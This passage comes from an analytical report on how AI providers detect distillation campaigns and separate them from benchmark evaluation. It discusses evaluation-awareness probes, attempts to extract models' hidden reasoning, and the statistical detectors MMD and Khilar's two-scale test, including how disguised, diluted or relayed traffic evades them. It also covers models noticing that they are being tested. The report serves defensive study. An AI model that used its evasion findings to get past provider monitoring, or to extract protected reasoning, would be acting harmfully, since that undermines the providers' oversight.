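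These are good results for telling evaluation from deployment, meaning ordinary use, but a provider needs to tell evaluation from harvesting, which is a third category. Harvested output goes into a training file, and none of the 20 questions includes that as an answer option. A harvester working through MATH also sends exactly what an evaluator sends. One question was whether the requester seems to know already what a good response would look like, and the answer is yes for both. A provider that excused all traffic classified as evaluation would probably also excuse a good deal of harvesting.

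The comparison traffic may also have been too easy to distinguish. Most of it came from people chatting or coding with a model, while much of a provider's API traffic comes from programs. Li and colleagues dropped one of Needham's questions because it assumed that real use always involves a human, and so mislabelled automated systems such as email sorters. They caution that their public collection is unlikely to match any provider's true traffic.

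The wording of the question also strongly affects the answer. GPT-5.4 answered "evaluation" only 0 to 5% of the time when Li and colleagues asked about the motivation behind conversations from two benchmarks of realistic work, but more than 89% of the time when they asked where the same conversations came from. Both answers are understandable, since these benchmarks use tasks that resemble real jobs. The identity of the model that wrote the replies also accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores for ordinary conversations. A provider that uses this method would have to test it on its own traffic, including examples of known harvesting.

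A provider can also examine its own model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text), which outsiders cannot do. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of six open models that separates tests from real use. They found it using 16 pairs of short prompts, with one prompt in each pair addressed to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They then tested it on real chat messages and questions from an honesty benchmark. The direction separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer, but it did worse than chance at several layers of the Olmo models.

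This would take little extra compute, because the provider's model has to compute its activations anyway. Checking the model's output for mentions of a test would work much less well. In the same study, at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty questions contained no sign that the model had noticed it was being tested. But the activation-based method has the same gap as asking a model outright, since its creators never tested whether it could distinguish harvesting from evaluation.

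### Topical spread

Raschka guessed that harvesting would cover a broad range of topics and benchmarks a narrow one. This seems to contradict Anthropic, which describes concentration in a few areas as a hallmark of harvesting. If both are right, a provider needs to know when each applies.

Distillation prompts may cover many kinds of task or focus on one skill. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that somebody was trying to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, across many tasks. However, Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that people often distil to transfer a specific skill, such as mathematical reasoning or coding.

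Some documents describe distillation as both broad and narrow in topic. A September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI lists nine kinds of capability that DeepSeek allegedly distilled, from legal work to creative writing. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the same advisory treats thousands to millions of queries on a single topic as a warning sign.

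Part of the explanation is that people count topics over different amounts of traffic. A common measure of spread is the effective number of topics:

```
effective number of topics = 1 / Σ p_i²
```

Here p_i is topic i's share of the traffic. The result is 1 if all the traffic is about one topic, and 10 if it is divided equally among ten. If a campaign has ten groups of accounts, each assigned a different topic, a provider gets 1 when it examines a single group and 10 when it has linked them all. Raschka was describing what a lab needs in total, and a provider that looks at one batch at a time may see only a small part of that.

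A list of topics can also hide how uneven the traffic is. If 90% of a campaign is about coding and nine other topics share the remaining 10%, someone could truthfully write that it covered ten topics, but the effective number of topics is only 1.2. The agencies' list gives no shares, so we can't tell from it whether DeepSeek's alleged harvesting was broad or concentrated. The list also combines traffic to models from four companies, and no single provider would have seen all of it. The agencies place this activity between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

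Prompts can be narrow in subject or in the skill the customer wants from the model. The campaign Google reported covered many subjects, but all of its prompts tried to get Gemini to write out its reasoning. The data-analyst prompt Anthropic reported could come with figures about hospitals, football or shipping. A classifier that sorts prompts by subject would label both sets of prompts broad, while one that sorts by skill would label both narrow. Anthropic's account of DeepSeek's traffic covers both skill and subject, listing reasoning as the target and describing the tasks as diverse.

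Benchmarks vary just as much in how many subjects they cover. MATH-500 covers one subject, or seven if the provider counts algebra, geometry and so on separately. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, has 57. An evaluator who runs the nine tests in the Intelligence Index covers general knowledge, coding, office work and more in a single afternoon. Raschka's expectation fits a single maths test well, but it fits MMLU badly and a large evaluation suite worse.

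Topical spread is therefore a poor signal by itself. An investigator who counts broad traffic as evidence of harvesting in one case and narrow traffic in the next can make any customer look guilty. Deciding what harvesting should look like before measuring the traffic prevents this. For example, the investigator might predict that a group of linked accounts will divide up the topics with little overlap, which an evaluator rarely has a reason to arrange. The investigator can also compare the mix of topics with known tests. If a customer's questions are spread over 57 subjects in the same proportions as MMLU, that breadth is no reason for suspicion.

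### Short answers and written-out reasoning

The type of answer a customer requests is often better evidence of its purpose than the question is. An evaluator with an answer key needs only the final answer, which may be a letter or a number. A harvester usually wants the whole solution, because a student model learns much more from 1,500 tokens of working than from the final answer alone.

A plain request to work step by step is almost no evidence of distillation. Evaluators have long made this request to improve models' scores, and they keep the reasoning to find out why a model failed. Ordinary customers want the reasoning too. The blogger O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that people who run agents need to see it because it often gives the first sign that an agent has gone off course.

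Requests for reasoning that the provider hides are more suspicious. Many reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the provider returns only a summary of that reasoning or none of it. According to O'Shei, OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work and found that those given the exact reasoning did better than those given summaries. Distillers therefore have a reason to seek the full reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who had been manipulating its models since early July to obtain this protected reasoning. They had not broken any encryption or entered a database.

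These prompts can look like ordinary requests. In the Google campaign, one instruction required Gemini's thinking to be in the main language of the user's message. A Korean speaker who wanted to follow the reasoning might write the same thing.

A request for hidden reasoning rules out the most common kind of benchmark run, since scoring a maths test doesn't require it, but the request could still be part of a security test. O'Shei reports that OpenAI has an internal benchmark of attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts. The attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. To check these figures, an outside researcher would have to send OpenAI the kind of prompts that its defences are designed to detect.

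The provider may still be able to tell security testing from harvesting by checking whether the attacks or the questions vary. A security tester tries many attacks and can use the same few questions for all of them, while a harvester who has found an attack that works keeps it and changes the questions. More than 100,000 prompts on a wide variety of tasks, all trying to bring out Gemini's reasoning, therefore look much more like harvesting. The check works badly at the start of a campaign, when a harvester is still trying different attacks. The unnamed lab that used about 12,000 requests to work out how to extract Claude's reasoning would have looked like a security tester until it chose its method.

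### Reasoning for an answer already given

In its most specific allegation about DeepSeek's prompts, Anthropic says the accounts gave Claude a completed response and asked it to imagine the internal reasoning behind it and write that reasoning out step by step. The question, reasoning and answer together form a complete training example for a reasoning model.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the September advisory describes the same technique as a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's restrictions to reach its hidden reasoning. That description may be too strong, because a model that has to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer writes a plausible explanation, which may differ from whatever led to the answer. Anthropic is more careful and says only that the technique generated training data of this type. The difference may not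 matter much to a harvester, as long as a student model improves by training on the text.

Prompts that supply the answer and ask the model to explain it are the strongest evidence of purpose among the prompts. An accuracy benchmark tests whether the model can find the answer, so its prompts leave the answer out. When the prompt already includes it, there is nothing to score with an ordinary answer key. A teacher may innocently send such prompts to get worked solutions for a class, as may a researcher studying how convincingly models explain answers they did not produce. Either might send a few hundred or a few thousand. It is hard to think of a reason to send them at scale, across a wide range of tasks, other than to get text for training.

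Outsiders cannot tell how many of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were requests for reconstructed reasoning, because Anthropic did not publish a breakdown. The exchanges also included grading tasks and requests for "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive queries. The case that DeepSeek was collecting training data is very strong if 100,000 of the exchanges were for reconstructed reasoning, but if only 500 were, somebody at the lab may just have been trying out an idea.

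### Grading for a score or for a reward

The DeepSeek accounts also asked Claude to grade answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. Anthropic says that this made Claude function as a reward model. In reinforcement learning, a student model writes answers, a reward model or some other test scores them, and the lab adjusts the student so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A model judge in an evaluation receives the same material and returns the same kind of score:

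```
to evaluate:  finished model answers → Claude grades → lab averages the grades
to train:     student answers → Claude grades → lab adjusts student → repeat
```

Using a model to grade answers is a normal part of evaluation. RAND, a research institute, tested five ways of building such graders, including some that use a single rubric and some that split the criteria into separate judgements. It tested them because the alternatives for open-ended tasks are crude automatic measures and expensive human graders.

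Short answers usually suggest evaluation, but in grading traffic they can also be training data. The customer trains a model on every reward, and a reward can be a single number, so a provider that looks only for long written solutions would miss this traffic.

The amount and arrangement of the grading may help distinguish training from evaluation. If each training step uses 128 questions and the student writes eight answers to each, training takes 1,024 grades per step, or about a million for 1,000 steps. If all 150,000 of DeepSeek's exchanges had been grades, they would have covered 146 such steps. The provider can also read the answers it has to grade. In training, these would usually come in groups answering the same question, and they should gradually improve as the student learns.

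In Interconnects, Lambert calls it "extremely unlikely" that Claude was supplying rewards to a live DeepSeek training run, because DeepSeek's access was spread over so many accounts. He thinks the lab was experimenting with rubrics. His view is plausible, since a live run has to wait for the grades at every step, and blocked or rate-limited accounts would keep interrupting it. But DeepSeek could have used the grades for training without a live run, either by scoring a stored set of answers and training on the best ones, or by training its own reward model to imitate Claude's grades.

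An innocent explanation fits the traffic almost as well. Labs repeatedly test saved versions of a model during training. If they use Claude as the judge, it receives groups of answers to the same questions from a model that keeps improving. This is evaluation, provided that the grades only inform the researchers and are not used in training. A fixed set of questions that returns at intervals would suggest such testing, while a large, changing pool would suggest that the grades are used as training rewards. Anthropic has not said which it saw, so the rubric grading is weaker evidence of harvesting than the reconstructed reasoning.

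A customer may also want new questions rather than answers or grades. Anthropic says some labs use Claude to write tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. Benchmark authors use models to draft test questions too, though they seldom need so many.

### Why several weak signals may be one

Several of these signals together are much stronger evidence when no single innocent explanation covers them all. A maths benchmark with five attempts per question produces repeated prompts, a single template, one narrow topic and requests for step-by-step work. These all follow from running one ordinary test, so they are not four independent warning signs. Requests for reconstructed reasoning on new questions every week are stronger evidence, because an evaluator with a fixed test would not ask for reconstructed reasoning or send new questions each week.

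| Signal | Why it may point to harvesting | Main innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt sent many times | Several answers to choose from | Averaging out noise in scores |
| One template with new content | Mass production of training examples | Test software, or an application with a fixed prompt |
| Retries mostly of failed questions | Only correct answers are worth keeping | Measuring success within several attempts |
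| Questions from a public training set | They come with correct answers for filtering | Scoring a larger set, or solved examples in test prompts |
| No match with any public test | New material for training | A private or rewritten test |
| Many topics | Training a general model | A general-knowledge test or a suite of tests |
| One topic | Training one skill | A single-subject benchmark |
| Step-by-step answers | More text to learn from | Better scores, and checking why a model failed |
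| Attempts to get hidden reasoning | It trains students better than summaries | Security testing |
| Reasoning for an answer already given | Completes a training example | Teaching material, or research on explanations |
| Grading against a rubric | Rewards for reinforcement learning | A model judge in an evaluation |

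## Statistical detectors and how they treat benchmark traffic

A statistical detector needs only a record of ordinary traffic, whereas the signals above require a provider to decide in advance what harvesting looks like. The detector measures how far new traffic departs from that record and flags unusually large departures. Its detection rate is the share of real campaigns or harvesting accounts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts or batches of traffic it flags. A benchmark run also departs from ordinary traffic, so a published false-positive rate means little to an evaluator unless the innocent traffic used to measure it included benchmark runs by similar evaluators.

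### Testing one account at a time

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) built PRADA, one of the first general detectors, for image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as a digit or a type of road sign. For each picture a customer sends, PRADA finds the most similar earlier picture from the same customer with the same label and records the distance between the two. An honest customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve. People copying image models at the time made many of their pictures by altering earlier ones by a fixed amount, so the same few distances kept coming up. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it raises an alarm if they fit a bell curve poorly.

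With suitable thresholds, PRADA caught all four kinds of attack that Juuti and colleagues tried at the time, with a false-positive rate between 0.0 and 0.6%. But the strictest threshold gave many false alarms on legitimate traffic from a simulated self-driving car, which sent 30 photographs of each road sign as it approached. The photographs formed tight clusters, so the distances between queries no longer followed a bell curve. An evaluator who sends every question five times has the same problem, because the repeated questions also form clusters.

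PRADA does not carry over to language models. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* ("model extraction" is the research term for copying a model through its API), Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested PRADA in its original form on text. PRADA did no better than chance, flagging 51.6% of innocent customers' streams and 49.0% of harvesters' streams. SEAT, a 2021 detector that looks for accounts with many pairs of similar queries, also did no better than chance, flagging 14.3% of innocent accounts and 15.0% of harvesting ones.

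One likely reason is that people who harvest language model outputs send natural questions. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that even with image models, PRADA misses copying attacks that use natural pictures instead of altered ones.

Testing accounts one at a time can also miss a campaign that spreads its requests across enough accounts that each looks ordinary. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses this for image models by comparing customers with one another, and it identified those working together with over 91% accuracy. It measures how far each query lies from the model's training images, which suits a classifier with a few dozen labels much better than a model that answers questions about anything. Recent work on text compares new traffic with past traffic instead.

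### Comparing a window of traffic with the past

Liu and colleagues test a traffic window, meaning a batch of requests that the provider examines together. The window may come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. Their method has four steps:

1. Turn every prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together.
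2. Measure the distance between the new window and a batch of past innocent prompts of the same size.
3. Repeat this with 20 different batches of past prompts and average the results.
4. Raise an alarm if the average is above a threshold.

The distance in step 2 is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It compares how similar prompts are within each batch to how similar they are across the two:

```
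MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y)

k(a, b) = exp( −‖a − b‖² / 2σ² )
```

Here x and x′ are two different past prompts, y and y′ are two different prompts from the new window, and k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how fast it falls. A common choice for σ is the median distance between all pairs of samples, according to *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026). Liu and colleagues use four widths, equal to half, one, two and four times that median, and average the results so that they depend less on any one width.

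As a simple example, suppose k is 1 when two prompts share a topic and 0 when they don't. Each average is then the chance that two randomly chosen prompts share a topic. Suppose past traffic is split equally among ten topics, one of them maths, so two past prompts share a topic 10% of the time. If the new window has the same mix, all three averages are 0.1, and MMD² is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0. If the new window is all maths, two of its prompts always share a topic, and MMD² is 0.1 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.9.

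| New window (illustrative) | Share of maths | Chance that two of its prompts share a topic | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 10% | 0.100 | 0 |
| 5% maths harvesting, 95% ordinary | 14.5% | 0.102 | 0.002 |
| 10% maths harvesting, 90% ordinary | 19% | 0.109 | 0.009 |
| All maths harvesting | 100% | 1.000 | 0.900 |

In both the toy formula and the real one, MMD² scales with the square of harvesting's share of the window. When harvesting makes up a tenth of the window, MMD² is a hundredth of its full value, which makes diluted harvesting hard to detect. Evaluators also have reason to worry, because in the toy example a window filled with MATH-500 scores the same 0.9 as one filled with maths problems for a training set. The score doesn't depend on how the answers are used.

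The provider can set the threshold without examples of harvesting. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of batches from past innocent traffic, computed MMD² for each pair, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. The measured false-positive rate was 0.3%, lower than the 5% this threshold would suggest, probably because step 3 scores each new window by averaging 20 comparisons. Averaging evens out chance variation, while the threshold comes from single comparisons, which vary more. When the researchers used only one comparison per window, the false-positive rate rose to 5.3%.

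### Results on 14 pairs of datasets

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 pairs of query sets, each with one source of harvesting prompts and one of innocent prompts. The harvesting prompts came from four published ways of copying language models. Each window held 1,500 prompts, and they varied how many of these were harvesting prompts. For comparison, they adapted six other detectors, including PRADA, to the same set-up.

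| Detector | Innocent windows flagged | Detected at 5% harvesting | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance scores each prompt by its distance from the centre of past traffic, then averages the scores. It did better than MMD when harvesting made up the smallest share of traffic, but it also flagged about one in seven windows without harvesting, which is too many false alarms for any busy provider.

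The averages hide large differences between pairs. At a 5% share, MMD detected every window for two pairs and only 4% of windows for two others. In those last two pairs, the harvester sent Wikipedia text and the innocent customers sent reading-comprehension questions, which closely resemble it.

Window size matters just as much. When harvesting made up 10% of the traffic, detection on five of the pairs rose from 4.8% with 100-prompt windows to 93.6% with 1,500-prompt windows. A provider therefore can't use this method for quick decisions about small accounts.

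The method also needs reference traffic that is free of harvesting. When Liu and colleagues replaced 5% of the reference traffic with harvesting prompts, the detector flagged 62.7% of windows without harvesting and caught only 0.3% of windows in which 5% of the traffic was harvesting. The same would happen in the toy example if the reference traffic contained the extra maths, because a window with the same extra maths would look normal and a window without it would look odd. This is a practical worry for any provider that has hosted a campaign for months without noticing.

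### When the innocent traffic is benchmark data

The source of the innocent prompts is the study's most important detail for telling evaluation from distillation. In 13 of the 14 pairs, they came from published datasets that researchers use to train and test language software: SQuAD and BoolQ (questions about a passage), tasks from the GLUE collection, film reviews, news articles and posts labelled for hate speech. The other pair used real conversations, all about medicine.

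Most of the attacks in the study copy a model built for one task, and the customers of a model that answers SQuAD questions would send questions like those in SQuAD. So the researchers took innocent prompts from the copied model's task. They used 80% of each innocent set as the record of past traffic and the remaining 20% to measure false positives.

The 0.3% is therefore the rate at which the detector flags one batch of SQuAD questions as unusual compared with other batches of SQuAD questions. It does not show that the detector would rarely flag benchmark runs on a general-purpose model. Other customers of such a model ask for recipes, code and legal letters, so an evaluator's SQuAD questions are unusual compared with the rest of the traffic. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often the detector would flag them in that setting.

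In one of the pairs tested, the innocent customers sent original SQuAD questions and the harvester sent SQuAD prompts wrapped in a template. MMD distinguished them perfectly, even when the wrapped prompts were only 5% of the window. Both sets came from SQuAD, so the detector was probably responding to the template. Evaluation software also wraps questions in templates, so a provider whose record held only unwrapped questions would presumably flag an evaluator who used one.

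Adding benchmark runs to the record of innocent traffic would make them look more normal, but it would do the same for harvesting that uses benchmark-like questions. Evaluators also come and go, so a record with a steady share of benchmark prompts would make a week with few benchmark runs look strange, just as harvesting in the record did.

The low false-positive rate also does not hold for ordinary chat. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reran the MMD test on real conversations with a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, and the actual rate was 11.6%. Liu and colleagues drew their reference and test prompts from the same shuffled pool, so the two differed only by chance. Real traffic changes from week to week as people take up new topics and heavy users come and go, and a threshold based on shuffled prompts does not account for those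 changes.

### Finding accounts that move together

Khilar, an independent researcher, asked what a provider can learn from prompts alone when a campaign has hidden every other link between its accounts. Khilar used data from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that identifies people only by a scrambled IP address, and treated each address as an account. The development data contained about a million messages from 98,331 addresses over 56 weeks, from April 2023 to April 2024. Khilar used the last 24 weeks for testing.

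In each test week, Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts with a campaign of 50 accounts. Each sent about 33 prompts a week, roughly as many as a typical user, for a total of about 1,640. Some campaigns used maths problems from MetaMathQA, a training set that researchers generated with a language model. Others used coding tasks, or Alpaca, a generated set of instructions on many subjects. A detection counted only if the alarm went off with the campaign present but not on comparable traffic without it.

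The detector looks for a group of accounts that depart from normal in the same way. It begins by condensing each account's prompts into a fingerprint of a few hundred numbers:

```
fingerprint_j = Σ exp( −i · ω_j · φ(x) ),   summed over the account's prompts x
```

Here φ(x) is the embedding of prompt x, ω_j is a randomly chosen direction, and i is the square root of −1. Each term is an arrow of length 1, and similar prompts give arrows pointing in similar directions. The arrows add up to a long one if an account's prompts stay on one topic, but mostly cancel out if the prompts move between topics.

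The program then adjusts every fingerprint for what was normal over the previous four weeks, so that asking about a popular topic does not make an account look suspicious. It compares the adjusted fingerprints of every pair of accounts and picks out the group that deviates most strongly in a shared direction.

What Khilar calls the two-scale test gives this group a score:

```
score = log(bunching by broad topic) − log(bunching by near-identical text)
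```

The score is high for a group that sends many different prompts about one subject. It is lower for a group that pastes the same text repeatedly, as innocent groups often do. Finally, the program compares the score with scores from whole past weeks and raises an alarm if it is in the top 1%. It uses whole weeks because they include coordination among ordinary users, such as Khilar's example of a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems. Shuffling prompts between accounts would remove these groups from the comparison data, and the detector would then treat the next one as a campaign.

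Khilar also built a variant called hollowed selection, in which the program picks the group using only the direction of each account's deviation, not its size. One person who asks only about chemistry therefore can't dominate the result, but fifty accounts that all lean slightly towards maths still stand out.

On the development weeks, the two-scale test caught 79% to 93% of the MetaMathQA campaigns, depending on the run. Detectors that test accounts one at a time caught at most 1%.

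Khilar had designed hollowed selection after seeing results on those same 24 weeks, which tends to make a detector look better than it is. Khilar therefore froze the whole system, wrote down 13 predictions and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, that had not been used in the design. The two-scale test caught 86% of the MetaMathQA campaigns, and hollowed selection caught all of them. False alarms occurred in just under 2% of cases, about twice the intended rate. This is much better evidence than most detection studies offer, but 17 weeks is a small sample, and all the false alarms fell in two or three of those weeks.

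### A maths benchmark sets off the same alarm

Khilar then planted innocent groups that each worked through the test questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, from either 3 or 10 accounts. In the development weeks, these groups set off the two-scale test 79% to 80% of the time, about as often as distillation did. In the later weeks, they set it off 87% to 88% of the time, slightly more often than the MetaMathQA campaign did.

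| Planted traffic (17 later weeks) | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Maths campaign, 50 accounts | 86% | 100% |
| GSM8K benchmark, 10 accounts | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K benchmark, 3 accounts | 88% | 34% |
| Random real prompts, 50 accounts | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing planted (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% |

A broad benchmark had a very different effect. In the development weeks, groups running MMLU, with its 57 subjects, set off the two-scale test only 2% to 7% of the time. Broad harvesting also went almost unnoticed, as the development results show when arranged by subject and purpose:

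| Two-scale test, development weeks | One subject | Many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting | 79–93% (MetaMathQA) | 1% (Alpaca) |
| Benchmark run | 79–80% (GSM8K) | 2–7% (MMLU) |

The rates differ greatly between columns but hardly at all between rows. This means the test distinguishes narrow traffic from broad traffic well but can barely tell harvesting from evaluation. Khilar likewise concludes that the test detects coordinated topic shift rather than extraction.

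The two-scale score detected the campaign 94% of the time when it used questions that people had written for GSM8K, more often than when it used generated questions. The test therefore responds to something other than a trace of machine-made training data. This contradicts the theory behind Khilar's original design, which was that training sets written by a language model would cover a topic without near-copies, and that this would make them detectable.

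Hollowed selection flagged the three-account benchmark only 34% of the time and still caught every maths campaign. It separates them by the number of accounts that lean the same way, so an evaluation team of ten people with an account each would be flagged every time, and a harvester with three accounts would presumably escape about as often as the three-account evaluator. Khilar did not test a benchmark run from a single account, which is how many researchers work.

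The false-alarm rate of just under 2% comes from weeks of consumer chat, where coordinated benchmark runs are probably rare, but such runs are routine on an API. If a group like Khilar's GSM8K runners appeared in 10% of weeks and set off the two-scale test 87% of the time, those weeks alone would contribute 8.7 percentage points and bring the overall rate to about 10%, compared with the provider's target of 1%.

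A provider can test how its detector treats evaluators, as Khilar did, by adding benchmark runs it knows to be genuine, such as its own staff's tests, to ordinary weeks of traffic and counting the alarms. Anyone judging a provider's claims about a detector should ask for that count.

### Why a better detector may not help

The provider could raise its threshold until the extra alarms stop. Khilar proves that this has an unavoidable drawback for every detector that relies only on prompts.

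Let α be the highest false-alarm rate that the provider will accept, as a share of weeks without a campaign. Let π be the chance that an innocent week contains a look-alike group, meaning innocent accounts whose prompts follow exactly the same statistical pattern as the campaign's and don't depend on what everyone else is sending. A week with a look-alike group and a week with a campaign are then statistically identical, so any detector raises an alarm equally often in both. The rest is short:

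```
α  ≥  P(alarm in an innocent week)
   ≥  π × P(alarm in a week with a look-alike group)
   =  π × P(alarm in a week with a campaign)

so    P(alarm in a week with a campaign)  ≤  α / π
```

The second line holds because weeks with a look-alike group are only some of the innocent weeks, and alarms in the others can only add to the total. If α is 1% and π is 10%, the detector can catch at most 0.01 / 0.10 = 10% of campaigns. For example, in 1,000 innocent weeks, the provider accepts 10 false alarms, and 100 of the weeks contain a look-alike group. Even if all 10 alarms fall in those 100 weeks, the detector flags only 10% of the look-alikes, so it can flag at most 10% of campaigns.

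| Share of innocent weeks with a look-alike group (π) | Highest possible detection rate at α = 1% |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | 100% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

The bottom rows may be the realistic ones for a large provider. Labs release models often, evaluators test each one, and in any given week some team is probably running a maths benchmark from several accounts. If those runs matched a distillation campaign exactly, a detector limited to a 1% false alarm rate would do no better than raising alarms at random.

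The provider can raise this limit by accepting more alarms, but not by using better embeddings or a cleverer statistic. When α and π are both 10%, the limit rises to 100%, because the provider can accept an alarm every time a group of either kind appears. Someone then has to examine those extra alarms, and Khilar recommends treating alarms as pointers for human review.

The limit is this strict only when look-alikes and campaigns are identical, so the provider can also look for differences between them. If the chance of an alarm differs between the two by at most d, the limit becomes α/π + d. With α at 1%, π at 10% and d at 20%, the detector could catch up to 30% of campaigns. A GSM8K run differs from a campaign because it stops after 1,319 questions and a rerun repeats them. Such differences help the provider more than another measure of how unusual the topics are. The provider can also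 use evidence from outside the prompts, such as when requests arrive or how other accounts react when it slows some accounts down.

A small difference can also add up over time. Khilar applies a classic result about repeated testing, which says that the average wait for a reliable alarm is roughly

```
weeks ≈ ln(1/α) / D
```

where D measures how much evidence one week of campaign traffic provides, on average, that it is not innocent. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, the wait is about nine weeks. If D is zero, waiting does not help. The formula assumes that the campaign keeps going and that each week's evidence is independent, so it is a best case. It would not help at all against a harvester who needs only a few days.

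Relays, in which a lab forwards its own customers' requests to another company's model, are the hardest case for this kind of detector. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did this. Real people wrote the forwarded prompts for ordinary reasons. If these prompts follow the same pattern as everyone else's, look-alikes are everywhere and π is close to 100%. Khilar did not simulate a relay and notes that one might still be detectable, for example because it mixes many people's conversations in a single account.

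### How far the results carry over to a real API

Khilar's experiments used consumer chat, but much API traffic comes from programs that send the same template repeatedly. An IP address is also a poor stand-in for an account, since thousands of people at a university may share one address and one person may use several. The detectors could do better or worse on a provider's own logs.

The campaigns also made up an unrealistically large share of accounts. Khilar's 50 accounts were between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each window, but in a service with 100,000 active accounts they would be 0.05%. To test smaller shares, Khilar pooled accounts from different weeks into larger populations. As the campaign's share fell from 20% to 0.5%, the two-scale test went from catching every campaign to catching none, even with a threshold chosen afterward to suit the data. At shares of 2.5% and below,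 Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate.

The difficulty at that scale was mostly finding the right accounts. When Khilar gave the scoring step the campaign's true membership, the campaign scored above the threshold at every population size. When Khilar supplied 30% of the members, searching for the accounts most similar to them recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. That search relied on the campaign's size, which a provider wouldn't know. Even so, the result suggests that prompt statistics are more useful for extending a list of suspected accounts than for starting one.

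Both studies also looked at harvesters who try to avoid detection. When Khilar disguised the maths campaign as more ordinary traffic, the two-scale test caught none of it in the later weeks, while hollowed selection still caught 50–96%, depending on the set-up. Liu and colleagues found that, in one setting with harvesting at a 5% share, disguise reduced MMD's detection rate from 84% to 70–78%. Disguise made no difference at shares of 10% or more.

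In both studies, disguising the traffic left the harvester with worse training data. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the accuracy of the copied model fell from 76% to 67%. Khilar trained a small student model on the data from each campaign and measured its score on GSM8K. The student started at 3.5% and gained 10.4 percentage points from 3,000 undisguised maths prompts. The best campaign that escaped every detector raised its score by 4.4 points, or 42% as much.

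Harvesters who escape detection do not necessarily lose more than half the benefit. Khilar's figure rests on one student model with 360 million parameters and one maths test of 400 problems, where 4.4 points is about 18 problems. The answers came from existing datasets, not from a live teacher. A somewhat larger student that could already do some maths gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts and nothing further from 900, and disguise did not measurably reduce its gain. Strong labs' own models are probably more like this second student, at least for skills they already have. The s1 project's success with 1,000 examples is consistent with this.

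No provider has published how often its innocent customers act alike, a figure that would settle most of these questions. Khilar estimated something close to it for WildChat by comparing real weeks with shuffled ones. In the development weeks, the strongest shared pattern among ordinary accounts was 1.14 times as strong as chance would produce. In the later weeks, only months apart and with the same kind of traffic, it was 2.22 times as strong. A provider that measured this only once could soon be basing its thresholds on outdated customer behavior.

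## Linking accounts and reading their timing

A provider can use account records to identify the first few accounts in a suspected campaign, then use the timing of requests to find more. Both kinds of evidence are good at showing that accounts are linked, but an evaluation team's accounts are also linked, so links alone are not enough to tell evaluation from harvesting.

### What account records add

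The most useful records are the payment method, the network address, the account's age, its region and the request metadata. Metadata is information sent alongside the prompt, such as the version of the software that sent the request.

| Record | What it may show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same payment method | One party pays for several accounts | A company with an account for each team |
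| Same network address | Requests come from one office or server | A university, or a rented cloud server |
| Matching metadata | The same person or program is behind several accounts | Popular software that sends the same values for everyone |
| Accounts opened together | Someone needed many accounts for one job | A class or a workshop |
| Unsupported region | The customer is breaking access rules | Travel, or a misleading network address |

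A match is stronger evidence when the matching value is rare. If a suspect account uses a program version that 40% of customers use, an unrelated account has a 40% chance of matching it. Two unrelated accounts will almost never have the same card number.

In its February announcement, Anthropic used these records first to link accounts to one another and then to link each group to a lab. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of traffic and coordinated their timing. Anthropic traced them to specific researchers at the lab through request metadata. Moonshot's hundreds of accounts were harder to recognise as one operation because they were of several types and used several routes to Claude, but their metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. It also says that in some cases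 other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

A match to a named researcher would be strong evidence of who sent the traffic, but Anthropic did not publish the metadata, so outsiders cannot judge how close the matches were. Even an exact match would not show why they sent it. The false accounts don't show this either, since a Chinese lab would need one just to run a benchmark on Claude.

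### The indicators in the government advisory

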